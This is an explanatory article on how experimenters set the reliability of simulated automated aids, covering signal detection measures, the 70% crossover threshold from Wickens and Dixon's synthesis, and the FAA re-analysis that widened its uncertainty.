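# Choosing the reliability of an automated aid in human-automation experiments: the lowest useful level and the effect of base rates

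## What a simulated aid is and how its reliability is counted

An automated aid is a system that tells a person whether some event, such as an equipment fault or an approaching threat, is present, while the person can also inspect the raw data. Examples include cockpit alerts that warn of a collision course and software that marks suspicious items in baggage X-rays. Such aids make mistakes because they work from uncertain information. For example, wind shifts, turbulence, or a pilot's decision to change course can upset a prediction that two aircraft will come too close (Colcombe, 2006, *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids Into Multi-Task Situations*).

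Researchers in human-automation interaction usually use a simulated aid to study how people perform with aids that are sometimes wrong. The experimenter decides in advance on which occasions the aid will give an alarm and on which it will stay silent, and therefore how often it will be right. The aid's reliability is the share of all occasions on which it is right, so an aid with a reliability of 0.75 is right three times out of four.

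### Why experimenters write a script

A working aid would suit this research poorly because its errors come at unpredictable times and the events it looks for may hardly ever happen. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes this difficulty in tests of a conflict-prediction tool for US air traffic controllers. Real traffic contains few conflicts because controllers resolve most of them before they occur, so the engineers who tested the tool shifted recorded flights in time until enough aircraft came too close to each other. Laboratory experimenters go further and write the whole sequence of events and aid responses themselves. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) notes that they also make the events more common than in real life.

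With a script, the experimenter controls when the aid errs. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had students watch a gauge for system failures in 30-second trials. Every failure and false alarm began between 5 and 12 seconds into the trial, which left at least 18 seconds to respond. A script can also give every participant the same number of errors, or even the same errors in the same places. Colcombe compared two kinds of alert on identical sequences of aircraft, so only the alert differed.

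The alternative is to simulate the aid's decision process and leave the number of errors to chance. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) did this in a task where people judged whether images of dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. For each image, a program drew a random number from a distribution centred on −1.5 if the image was mostly blue and on 1.5 if it was mostly orange. The aid answered "orange" if the number was above zero. Such an aid is right 93% of the time on average, which means about seven errors in a block of 100 images, but one participant might see four and another ten.

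### The four outcomes and the measures built on them

Researchers name the four possible outcomes of each occasion in a script using terms from signal detection theory, a framework for describing decisions under uncertainty. When the event is present, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When the event is absent, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

An experiment published in 2007 supplies a complete script. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, asked twelve student pilots to watch a small traffic display on which a new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, 80 in each condition. The pilots had to pick out the aircraft that would come within 3 miles of their own, which counted as conflicts. An alert helped them: the border of the display turned red, or a synthesized voice said "conflict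 conflict". The experimenters told the pilots that it might miss some conflicts and announce others that were not there. Its responses in the first experiment were these:

| | Conflict | No conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 36 hits | 10 false alarms | 46 |
| Silence | 10 misses | 24 correct rejections | 34 |
| Total | 46 | 34 | 80 |

Six measures follow directly from the counts.

| Measure | Formula | Value in this script |
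|---|---|---|
| Base rate: how often the event is really present | (hits + misses) / all occasions | 46/80 = 0.575 |
| Reliability: how often the aid is right | (hits + correct rejections) / all occasions | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Hit rate: share of real events that the aid announces | hits / (hits + misses) | 36/46 = 0.78 |
| False-alarm rate: share of non-events that set off an alarm | false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) | 10/34 = 0.29 |
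| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of alarms that are true | hits / (hits + false alarms) | 36/46 = 0.78 |
| Negative predictive value (NPV): share of silences that are true | correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses) | 24/34 = 0.71 |

Wickens and Colcombe describe about half of the aircraft as conflicts, though their counts make it 57.5%.

The hit rate and the PPV are easy to confuse. The hit rate is the proportion of real events that set off an alarm, and the PPV is the proportion of alarms that are true. They are equal in this script only because it has as many misses as false alarms. In Schuler's example, with 32 hits, 8 misses, 24 false alarms and 36 correct rejections, the hit rate is 0.80 but the PPV is 0.57. When a participant hears an alarm and does not yet know whether the event is real, the PPV is the probability that it is. The gap between the two measures can become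 very wide when events are rare.

An aid's measured reliability depends on what the experimenter counts as an occasion. In the traffic task each aircraft is one occasion, so a correct rejection is easy to recognise. When someone watches a gauge continuously, there is no natural unit for counting the times when nothing happened and the aid was silent. Rein and colleagues found many studies that had false alarms but no defined correct rejections.

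They also showed how much the choice can matter. The engineers who tested the conflict-prediction tool had counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 4,000 feet vertically, including many pairs that controllers would dismiss at a glance. When every correct silence was counted, the best version of the tool in one set of tests had a reliability of 0.964. When correct silences were left out, so that reliability was hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms, the best score in the same tests was 0.192. The same change would lower the reliability of Wickens and Colcombe's alert from 0.75 to 0.64 (36/56). Reliability figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both counted occasions in the same way.

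### Sensitivity and criterion

Reliability also combines how well a detector distinguishes events from non-events with how readily it gives an alarm, two properties that signal detection theory separates. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the example of a psychologist who diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in any child who scores 10 or more on a checklist. Children with the disorder tend to score higher, but the two groups' scores overlap. The cut-off of 10 is the criterion. Lowering it leads to more diagnoses among both children with the disorder and children without it, and raising it leads to fewer in both groups.

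Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. A d′ of 0 means that the scores do not separate the groups at all. Moving the cut-off leaves d′ unchanged, provided that both sets of scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with the same spread. The formula needs only two of the rates above:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

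Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A proportion of one half gives 0, larger proportions give positive numbers and smaller ones negative numbers. For the traffic alert, z(0.78) is 0.77 and z(0.29) is −0.55, so d′ is about 1.33, the value that Wickens and Colcombe report. (Unrounded rates give 1.32.)

The usual measure of the criterion, c, uses the same two numbers: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]. Zero means no bias, and a negative value means a bias towards alarms. The traffic alert has a c of about −0.12, which agrees with Colcombe's description of the same script as slightly biased towards alarms.

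A scripted aid has no scores or cut-off, so its d′ and c describe a hypothetical detector that would have produced the same counts by using them. If the aid never misses, its hit rate is 1, z is infinite and d′ has no finite value. The same problem arises when a participant makes no errors, and a common remedy, which Dixon and colleagues used, is to assume half an error.

The second experiment of Wickens and Colcombe shows why researchers should report the criterion along with the reliability. Twelve new pilots used an alert with 42 hits, 4 misses, 16 false alarms and 18 correct rejections. It was again right 60 times out of 80, so its reliability was still 0.75. But the hit rate rose from 0.78 to 0.91, so the alert missed far fewer conflicts, and the false-alarm rate rose from 0.29 to 0.47, so nearly half of the harmless aircraft set it off. The criterion, c, moved to −0.64. Researchers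 call such an aid false-alarm-prone, and they call an aid whose errors are mostly misses miss-prone. The d′ of the second alert is 1.43 on these counts. Wickens and Colcombe report 1.54, which fits a slightly different tally they also give, of 40 conflicts and 40 non-conflicts.

### What the participant does with the aid

The balance of misses and false alarms matters because a person must decide separately what to do when the aid gives an alarm and what to do while it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer calls acting on the aid's alarms "compliance" and trusting its silence "reliance". "Dependence" covers both. On the simplest account, false alarms reduce compliance, so people respond late or stop responding, and misses reduce reliance, so people check the raw data even when the aid reports nothing. Researchers disagree about whether the two effects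 are this separate.

Wickens and Colcombe measured compliance and reliance by response time. A quick response to a true alarm indicated high compliance. A slow response to a conflict that the alert had missed indicated high reliance, since a pilot who takes silence to mean there is no conflict has little reason to look at the traffic.

Checking the raw data takes attention away from other work, so many experiments include a concurrent task. The pilots in the traffic study used a joystick to keep a drifting cursor inside a rectangle in the middle of the screen, with the traffic display in the upper right corner. Their instructions gave the joystick task slightly more weight, because flying the aircraft comes before navigating it. A concurrent task can reveal a drop in performance that the aided task alone would hide, because a pilot who no longer trusts the alert may still find every conflict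 but do worse at the joystick task.

To tell whether an aid is worth having, an experimenter needs a baseline condition, in which participants do the same task without it. Wickens and Colcombe had no baseline, so their results can show how the alerts compare with each other but not whether either was better than no alert. The NASA study *Automation* compared performance on exactly the same events with and without a decision aid. This made it possible to conclude that when participants overlooked events the aid had not announced, the cause was the presence of the aid and not a general tendency to complacency. With a baseline and several levels of reliability, an experimenter can also look for the crossover point, the reliability at which people do equally well with and without the aid. According to Rein and colleagues, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon put this point at 0.70 in a 2007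 synthesis of earlier experiments.

### The choice of a level

An experiment on how people cope with an aid's errors needs enough errors to measure their responses. In a session of 80 occasions, an aid with a reliability of 0.95 makes four errors. If half are misses and half are false alarms, each participant meets two of each kind, and an average over two responses is a very rough measurement. Dixon and colleagues saw this weakness in earlier experiments, including their own. Participants had typically met only two or three errors of one kind, and some apparent effects were too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

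One solution is to run more trials. In *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse*, 24 people each made 2,400 decisions about whether aircraft would come too close, either unaided or with an aid that was right 90% of the time. This is feasible when each decision is quick, but with the 30-second trials of the gauge experiment, 2,400 decisions would take each participant 20 hours.

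The other solution is to use a less reliable aid, as Dixon and colleagues did. One group's aid gave 32 false alarms and no misses in 80 trials, and another group's gave 32 misses and no false alarms. Both aids had a reliability of 0.60. This produced plenty of errors to analyse, but the baseline group, which had no aid, did better on both the gauge and the concurrent tracking task than the two groups with unreliable aids did on average. Wickens and Colcombe warn that people may keep depending on such an aid when they would do better to ignore it. An experimenter who set out to study how people work with a useful aid would then be measuring their failure to give up a harmful one.

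## Where the seventy percent threshold comes from

A single experiment on one task, such as the gauge experiment, cannot show how reliable an aid must be in general. To find a general answer, Wickens and Dixon statistically combined the findings of many studies in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (2007), which put the crossover point at 0.70. Their meta-analysis was informal because they used a simple score instead of measuring how large each effect was.

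The most detailed later account of their method is by Rein and colleagues, who repeated the exercise for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) using different statistics.

### Which experiments they included

An experiment had to meet four conditions:

1. Participants could see all the raw data they needed, and the aid had no information that they lacked.
2. There was a baseline condition, and at least one condition with an aid that was sometimes wrong.
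3. The published account gave enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability.
4. Participants met the aid's errors in training, or at least knew that it was imperfect.

Many of the experiments also tested a perfect aid, but Wickens and Dixon left those results out.

The first of these conditions limits the threshold to tasks that a person could also do alone. A smoke alarm in an empty building would not qualify, since nobody is there to notice the smoke, and it could be worth having at a much lower reliability. The fourth condition limits the threshold to people who expect errors. Someone who believes an aid is perfect may respond very differently to its first mistake.

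Published counts of the studies that met the synthesis's conditions differ. The article's abstract gives 20, Rein and colleagues give 16, and Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, give 22. The counts may differ partly because a paper with two experiments can count as one study or two. The FAA team's figures are also inconsistent, since they kept nine of the 16 studies for their re-analysis but name eight that they dropped, which makes 17.

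Rein and colleagues count 35 comparisons between an aid and a baseline, and each comparison, rather than each study, was one data point. A single study could supply several comparisons if it tested more than one level of reliability or workload, or used more than one measure of performance. Most of the comparisons concerned the aided task, and some concerned a concurrent task.

### How a result becomes a score

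Wickens and Dixon gave each comparison an "impact score", which depended on whether the difference from the baseline was statistically significant. A difference is significant, by the usual convention, if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. The scores were as follows:

| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| +2 | Significantly better than another level of the aid that was itself significantly better than the baseline |
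| +1 | Significantly better than the baseline |
| 0 | No significant difference |
| −1 | Significantly worse than the baseline |
| −2 | Significantly worse than another level of the aid that was itself significantly worse than the baseline |

The gauge experiment, one of the studies in the synthesis, shows how the rule works. Dixon and colleagues compared the baseline group with each of the two groups whose aid had a reliability of 0.60, looking at the participants' own d′ in detecting failures and how quickly they responded.

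| Aid and measure | Baseline | With the aid | Significant? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm-prone, d′ | 3.03 | 2.04 | Yes | −1 |
| False-alarm-prone, response time | 0.82 s | 1.91 s | Yes | −1 |
| Miss-prone, d′ | 3.03 | 2.61 | No | 0 |
| Miss-prone, response time | 0.82 s | 0.88 s | No | 0 |

Wickens and Dixon sometimes averaged over several measures, so these four results may not have entered their analysis as four separate points. The two aids were equally reliable but had different scores because one made only false alarms and the other made only misses. The example still shows a weakness of the method, since an analysis of reliability alone cannot explain that difference.

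The second weakness is that a sizeable effect can score 0. Participants with the miss-prone aid had a lower d′ than the baseline group, but with only seven people in one group and eight in the other, the difference could easily have been due to chance. Rein and colleagues later calculated effect sizes for this experiment by dividing each difference from the baseline by the standard deviation of performance. One of the results for the miss-prone aid was about one standard deviation in favour of having no aid, which is large by the usual standards, but it was not significant and so would score 0. In another experiment, on an artificial detection task, an aid with a reliability of 0.95 improved performance by only 0.43 of a standard deviation, but this difference was significant and would score +1.

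Scores of 2 and −2 were rare. If performance with an aid of 0.80 reliability was significantly worse than the baseline, and performance with an aid of 0.60 reliability was significantly worse than with the first aid, the first scored −1 and the second −2. An aid tested on its own could never score −2, however much it harmed performance. A score of −2 also doesn't mean twice as much harm as −1, although the next step of the analysis treats the scores as evenly spaced.

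### From the scores to a crossover point

Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line to the scores by linear regression:

impact score = a + b × reliability

Here b is the slope, the rise in the score per unit of reliability, and a is the intercept. The crossover point, −a/b, is the reliability at which the line reaches zero.

Five invented results are enough to show how this works, and how much can depend on one of them:

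| Reliability | Score, first version | Score, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | +1 | +1 |
| 0.95 | +1 | +1 |

In the first version, the best-fitting line has a slope of 4.44 and a constant of −3.13, so it reaches zero at about 0.70. In the second version, the one harmful result is no longer significant, perhaps because fewer people took part. The line has a slope of 2.78 and a constant of −1.68, so it reaches zero just above 0.60. The line still crosses zero even though no aid did significant harm, because a straight line that fits the benefits at high reliability has to go below zero somewhere.

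A single result has much less influence among 35, but harmful results were scarce in the real data too. According to Rein and colleagues, only five of the 16 studies had any condition or measure on which an aid was significantly worse than the baseline. Most of the evidence therefore shows how the benefit shrinks as reliability falls.

The real line had a significant upward slope and crossed zero at 0.70. Rein and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of crossover points compatible with the data, as 0.63 to 0.77, while Onnasch and colleagues give 0.65 to 0.75. Both intervals are centred on 0.70, and neither group explains why they differ. The wider one is the safer choice because it implies less precision and comes from the fuller description of the analysis.

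Even the wider interval may be too narrow. The standard calculation assumes that every data point is independent, but results from the same study often share participants, a task and a baseline group. If that baseline group happened to do unusually well, every aid in the study would look worse than it was.

The reliability figures are also not all comparable, because not every experiment counted occasions in the same way. One of the five studies in which an aid significantly worsened performance was a simulated drone flight that Dixon and Wickens published in 2006. Rein and colleagues list one of its aids with a reliability of 0.64, a hit rate of 0.94 and a PPV of 0.67. These numbers are consistent only if the reliability figure excludes the occasions when the aid was correctly silent. The figure of 0.60 in the gauge experiment includes those occasions, so a regression that uses both figures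 treats two different measures as the same.

### Why reliability mattered more under high workload

Wickens and Dixon also found that reliability affected performance more strongly when workload was high. They attribute this to busy people depending on the aid to protect the concurrent task. People with attention to spare can check the raw data, catch the aid's misses and dismiss its false alarms, so its reliability makes less difference. When they are fully occupied, they can check less, so a reliable aid helps a great deal, but an unreliable aid's errors are more likely to go uncorrected.

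An experiment from the same laboratory shows how large the difference can be. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005), 39 student pilots flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched gauges for system failures. Some failures came while a pilot was only keeping the drone on course, and others during the close inspection of a target, when workload was high. One group had no alert for failures, one had a perfect alert, and two had alerts described as 60% reliable.

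| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

At low workload, pilots with any alert, even an imperfect one, responded significantly faster than pilots without one, and nobody missed a failure. At high workload, pilots with an imperfect alert detected far fewer failures than pilots with no alert. Performance on the main task, flying to each target and reporting on it, suffered little in any group. This fits the idea that people protect the work they consider most important and let their performance on the aided task drop. The percentages are rough because each pilot met only ten failures in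 the whole experiment.

According to these results, the same aid can be above the crossover point when its user has little to do and below it a minute later, when the user is busier. The 0.70 figure is an average across experiments with very different workloads.

The label "60% reliable" is imprecise here too. Each imperfect aid made four errors against ten failures, but some of those errors were false alarms, which happened when there was no failure. If we count each hit, miss and false alarm as one occasion, the false-alarm-prone aid was right on 9 of 13 occasions (0.69) and the miss-prone aid on 7 of 11 (0.64).

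### Sixty or seventy?

Some writers also attribute a threshold of "about sixty percent" to Wickens and Dixon. No known publication by either of them gives that figure, and the earlier version of their synthesis does not appear to be its source.

That earlier version was a 2005 University of Illinois technical report, *Is there a magic number 7 (to the minus 1)?* In March 2006 Dixon and colleagues listed the work, under the same title, as a journal article in press, so the report and the article are two versions of one work. The question was dropped from the title by the time the article appeared in 2007. It plays on the psychologist George Miller's famous 1956 article about the "magical number seven" in human memory. "To the minus 1" seems to mean moving the decimal point one place, which turns 7 into 0.7. Reading it as a subtraction would give six, but there is no evidence that the sixty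 percent version of the threshold began that way.

The best evidence of what the technical report concluded comes from the 2005 drone experiment, where Wickens and colleagues cite the report for a threshold of approximately 70% and describe reliabilities of around 60% as "well below" it. The journal version also covers the gauge experiment, which Dixon and colleagues wrote up only after the technical report. So the set of studies seems to have changed between the two versions, while the estimate stayed at about 0.70.

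Wickens later gave a higher figure. In their 2007 traffic-display study, Wickens and Colcombe cite the synthesis and an experiment by other researchers for a threshold "around r = .75", where r is reliability. They equate this with a d′ of 1.35, the sensitivity of a detector that is right 75% of the time when events and non-events are equally common and it makes as many misses as false alarms. Under the same conditions, a reliability of 0.70 corresponds to a d′ of 1.05 and a reliability of 0.60 to 0.51.

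The sixty percent version most likely comes from confusing the threshold with a level that experimenters often test. The drone experiment and the gauge experiment both used aids described as 60% reliable, and other researchers have chosen 60% because it lies below the threshold. For instance, *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) describes an experiment in which the accuracy of an AI adviser fell from 100% to 60%, a level chosen for being under "the standard 70% threshold". A reader who remembers that researchers used 60% to study poor automation could easily mistake it for the threshold.

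Wickens and Dixon's published estimate of the threshold is 0.70, and 0.60 lies below both versions of its confidence interval. By their analysis, an aid with a reliability of 0.60 does harm on average, so an experimenter could not cite their synthesis to justify 0.60 as the lowest useful level.

### What the crossover point means

On average across the experiments in the synthesis, people did worse with an aid than without one if its reliability was below the crossover point of 0.70, and better if it was above. At 0.70 the expected benefit is zero, so reaching that figure is not enough to make an aid acceptable. Based on the wider interval, the synthesis gives reasonable confidence that aids help on average only if their reliability is above 0.77.

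An aid's errors can also matter when its reliability is above 0.70. An aid with a reliability of 0.85 can cause many mistakes that a perfect aid would not. The 2023 study of an AI adviser describes the threshold as the point at which poor automation begins to affect people, but the crossover point marks only where the harm from these mistakes cancels the benefit of having the aid.

Some benefits found at 70% reliability are not evidence about the crossover point. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) reports that people inspected products faster and more accurately when a 70% reliable AI system explained its judgements. The comparison was with an AI system that gave no explanations, not with a baseline condition.

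The confidence interval describes the uncertainty about where the average line crosses zero, and individual tasks can have crossover points well outside it. More experiments of the same kind would narrow the interval, but the crossover points would still vary as much from task to task.

Onnasch and colleagues called 70% a "critical cut-off" and expected an aid below it to do harm. They tested four miss-prone alarm systems in a simulated flight task. All four groups did better than a group without alarms on the monitoring task that the alarms supported. This was true even of the group whose system had a stated reliability of 68.75%, although those participants had to spend more attention on monitoring and did relatively worse on one of their other tasks. The experiment tests the 70% threshold less directly than it appears to, because Onnasch and colleagues defined reliability as the hit rate,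 the share of critical events that the system announced. If a system never gives false alarms, its overall accuracy is higher than its hit rate, because accuracy also counts the times it was correctly silent.

Xu, Ma and colleagues report a clearer exception in *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*. Participants identified vehicle types with help from a system that was right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The system still helped at 70%, but at 50% it made performance slightly, but not significantly, worse. They put the crossover point for their task at about 55%, well below the interval Wickens and Dixon found for the average.

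## Whether the threshold survives re-analysis

In November 2012, Rein and colleagues repeated the synthesis with more rigorous statistics. The FAA wanted to know whether its conflict-prediction tool was accurate enough to put on air traffic controllers' radar screens, and a general threshold would have given it a standard. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues published a conference version in 2013, *Meta-analysis of the Effect of Imperfect Alert Automation on System Performance*. The new crossover point was 0.65, close to Wickens and Dixon's 0.70, but the data leave it much less certain than the original confidence interval suggested.

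### A different measure and a different set of studies

The FAA team kept the four conditions for including an experiment but replaced the impact scores with a standard measure of effect size, Cohen's d:

d = (mean performance with the aid − mean performance in the baseline condition) / standard deviation of performance

A positive d means that people did better with the aid, and a negative d that they did better without it. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. (Cohen's d is unrelated to the sensitivity measure d′.)

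With effect sizes, a large effect in a small experiment no longer counts as zero, and two nearly identical results no longer receive different scores just because they fall on either side of the 5% cut-off for significance.

Calculating d requires a direct comparison between a baseline and one particular aid, and eight of the original studies did not provide this comparison. Four had no baseline condition similar enough to the aided conditions, three compared the baseline only with the average of several aids of different reliability, and one gave too little detail. Rein and colleagues dropped these eight and added three others, two of them published after 2007. The resulting 12 studies yielded 34 comparisons because Rein and colleagues counted every measure and display format separately, whereas Wickens and Dixon had sometimes averaged them.

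The stricter selection dropped three of the five studies in the original synthesis in which an aid did significant harm. That left very little evidence about the harmful end of the scale, where a crossover point has to be found.

### The new crossover point

The best-fitting line through the 34 comparisons was:

d = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

At the crossover point, d is zero, so 7.11 × reliability = 4.64 and the reliability is 0.65. Each increase of ten percentage points in reliability adds about 0.7 of a standard deviation to the predicted benefit. The predicted d is −0.37 at a reliability of 0.60 and 1.05 at a reliability of 0.80.

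Individual results often fall far from the line. The correlation between reliability and effect size was 0.49 (p = 0.003), so reliability accounted for about 24% of the variation in effect size. In an artificial visual search task, aids with a reliability of 0.67 improved performance by about three standard deviations, although the line predicts almost no benefit at that level. In a simulated drone flight, an aid with a reliability of 0.80 made performance slightly worse on both measures.

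Rein and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in the crossover point by bootstrapping. They drew 34 comparisons at random, with replacement, from the original 34 and fitted a line to them. Over a million repetitions, the middle 95% of the crossover points ran from 0.39 to 0.72.

This interval is more than twice as wide as either interval reported for the original synthesis. It extends much further below 0.65 than above it, probably because a random set with few harmful results gives a flatter line, which meets zero at a much lower reliability. The lower end is below 0.50, the reliability of a coin toss. The interval also includes 0.60, which both original intervals excluded, so on this analysis an experimenter who chooses an aid with a reliability of 0.60 cannot be confident that it is below the crossover point.

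The team also checked for results with an unusually strong influence on the line and found two, both from a 2002 visual search experiment by St. John and Manes, in which an aid with a reliability of 0.95 produced effects of 5.78 and 6.46. Without them, the crossover point moved only from 0.65 to 0.62, but the correlation fell to 0.36 and was barely significant (p = 0.046). Refitting the line to the remaining 32 comparisons in the team's table gives a slope of about 3.7, roughly half the original, so the line predicts much less benefit from a good aid.

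### How much depends on two studies

Only two of the 12 studies, the gauge experiment and the simulated drone flight that Dixon and Wickens published in 2006, found negative effects. The same research group ran both, with similar tasks. Rein and colleagues concluded that it would be impossible to interpolate a crossover point without these two studies.

Their table shows why. The other ten studies supply 24 comparisons, none of them negative, and the lowest reliability among them is 0.67. The correlation across these 24 is only about 0.19, and the fitted line reaches zero at a reliability of about 0.30. The 0.30 figure is not a usable estimate because it comes from extending a weak trend far beyond the data.

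The bootstrap interval understates this problem because the program resampled the 34 comparisons as if they were independent. The two studies contribute ten of them, and a resample of 34 comparisons would leave out all ten less than once in 100,000 times. If the program had resampled whole studies instead, about one resample in nine would have left out both studies, and the lower end of the interval would probably have been well below 0.39.

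The two studies also differ from most of the others in their task design, which is separate from the aid's reliability. In both, participants did several tasks at once, and the team compared performance on a task other than the main one. The table contains 12 comparisons of this kind, including all nine negative effects. Its 19 comparisons from single-task experiments are all positive.

The aids in the single-task experiments were also more reliable, averaging 0.84 against 0.66 for the comparisons on lower-priority tasks. The regression therefore partly compares busy people who had poor aids with undistracted people who had good ones, so some of the apparent effect of reliability could be an effect of workload. Wickens and Dixon's finding that reliability matters more under high workload makes this more plausible.

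The other ten studies may have shown no harm because their aids were too reliable, and harm might have appeared at reliabilities of 0.50 or 0.60. Alternatively, aids at these levels may harm only people who have several things to do, so someone with a single task could benefit from a much worse aid. The 34 comparisons cannot show which explanation is right, because none of the single-task experiments used an aid with a reliability below 0.67.

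Like the original 0.70, the crossover point of 0.65 is an average over different ways of counting occasions. In some experiments, correct rejections made up as much as 95% of occasions. One aid in the table has a reliability of 0.95 even though it announced only 40% of the real events.

The team did not recommend 0.65 as a standard for air traffic control, because the interval was wide, only one of the 12 studies concerned air traffic control, and most participants were not experts in their task. They also thought the limited training in these experiments might have exaggerated the harm, since people who know when an aid is likely to be wrong should suffer less from its errors.

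### Hit rate, false alarms and PPV

Rein and colleagues tested whether three more specific measures of the aid's accuracy would predict its benefit better. They tested each measure on the comparisons for which they could calculate it.

| Measure of the aid | Comparisons | Correlation with d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 34 | 0.49 | 0.003 |
| Hit rate | 30 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| PPV | 30 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
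| False-alarm rate | 22 | −0.41 | 0.06 |
| False-alarm rate, without four influential results | 18 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The hit rate alone was, unsurprisingly, a poor predictor, since an aid can signal every event by giving an alarm most of the time. The false-alarm-prone aid in the gauge experiment had a hit rate of 1 and worsened performance by more than two standard deviations. An aid for identifying friendly and enemy soldiers also had a hit rate of 1, but it gave far fewer false alarms and improved performance by 1.59 standard deviations.

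The PPV results were just as inconsistent. In St. John and Manes's visual search experiment, an aid whose alarms were true only 23% of the time improved performance by 1.02 on one measure and 1.84 on another. In the drone flight, an aid whose alarms were true 94% of the time made performance worse.

The false-alarm rate at first seemed more promising, but its relationship with the aids' benefit depended on four results. In the full data, aids with more false alarms tended to help less, and the fitted line crossed zero at a false-alarm rate of 0.51. The four results were the two very large benefits from the visual search experiment and the two large harms from the gauge experiment, where the aid gave an alarm on 80% of non-events. When the team removed them, the relationship reversed, and aids with more false alarms appeared to help more. This is unlikely to mean that false alarms are beneficial,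 because the remaining aids with high false-alarm rates mostly came from single-task experiments on driving, baggage screening and combat identification, where every aid helped.

The analysis shows that there is no basis yet for a general cut-off on hit rate, false alarms or PPV, but it does not show that these measures are unimportant. With 30 comparisons, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from a weak negative relationship to a moderately strong positive one. The experiments also differed in many other ways, which could easily have hidden a real effect.

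### Better aids still help more

The evidence that benefit rises with reliability is stronger than the evidence for the crossover point. Six of the 12 studies tested aids at two levels of reliability on the same task. The table below averages the effect sizes that Rein and colleagues list for each level.

| Task | Lower reliability | Average d | Higher reliability | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
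| Simulated drone flight | 0.64 | −0.58 | 0.80 | −0.18 |
| Air traffic control | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Driving | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 1.69 |
| Visual search | 0.75 | 1.43 | 0.95 | 6.12 |
| Combat identification | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 1.59 |
| Artificial detection task | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

The more reliable aid had the better result in all six pairs. If reliability made no difference, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 64. Differences between tasks cannot explain the pattern, although some pairs of aids also differed in the kind of error they made. In the later flight experiment by Onnasch and colleagues, the group with the most reliable alarm system also performed best.

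The same table shows that the evidence for a common threshold is weak. The average effect is negative at both the lower and higher reliability levels in the drone flight study and positive at both levels in the other five, so none of the six studies shows a change from harm to benefit. If the drone task has a crossover point, it is probably above 0.80, while the one for air traffic control is probably below 0.67. The figure of 0.65 comes entirely from comparing different experiments.

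### Newer evidence

No later meta-analysis appears to have re-estimated the crossover point, and researchers still cite the original synthesis. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a 2025 article, attributes a critical threshold "in the range of 70–75%" to that synthesis and does not mention the FAA team's wider interval.

Two recent meta-analyses cover related questions. Schuler combined experiments on how often people follow an aid, ignore it or check the raw data. He found that people followed alarms more often as the PPV rose and trusted silence more often as the NPV rose. His analysis covers how people use the aid, so it does not show how unreliable an aid must be before people perform better without it.

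The other is much larger. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments in which people worked with generative AI. The October 2026 version combines 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61).

This average cannot replace the crossover point. Vaccaro and colleagues did not relate the benefit to the aid's reliability. They also excluded rule-based aids and experiments that only simulated an AI system, so the scripted aids used in most human-automation experiments would not qualify. The results also varied greatly, and the researchers estimated that about 93% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

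One of their findings bears on the idea of a general threshold. In the experiments that also measured the AI system on its own, people gained a great deal from it when it was better at the task than they were, but not when they were better. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as exploratory because the experiments also differed in other ways. If it holds for simpler aids, an aid with a reliability of 0.70 could help a novice but not an expert.

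How an aid presents its judgement may also matter. A further analysis in *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* compared three groups of people inspecting products: one without AI, one with a 70% reliable AI system, and one with an equally reliable system that also gave explanations. The group whose system gave no explanations did no better or worse than the group without AI, as expected with a crossover point of 0.70. The group that received explanations outperformed both, although its system was wrong just as often.

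## Why a poor aid can be worse than none

In the experiments behind the threshold, participants could always see the raw data, so they could ignore an unhelpful aid and do as well as people with no aid. Yet in a few experiments, including two of the 12 that Rein and colleagues re-analysed, people with an aid did worse. The usual explanation is that the aid's errors take up attention.

### How errors use up attention

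A person might have to keep a moving cursor on target with a joystick while also watching a gauge elsewhere on the screen. Without an aid, they have to keep glancing at the gauge to catch a failure, and each glance takes time from the cursor. With a perfect aid, they can ignore the gauge until the alarm sounds and give the cursor nearly all their attention.

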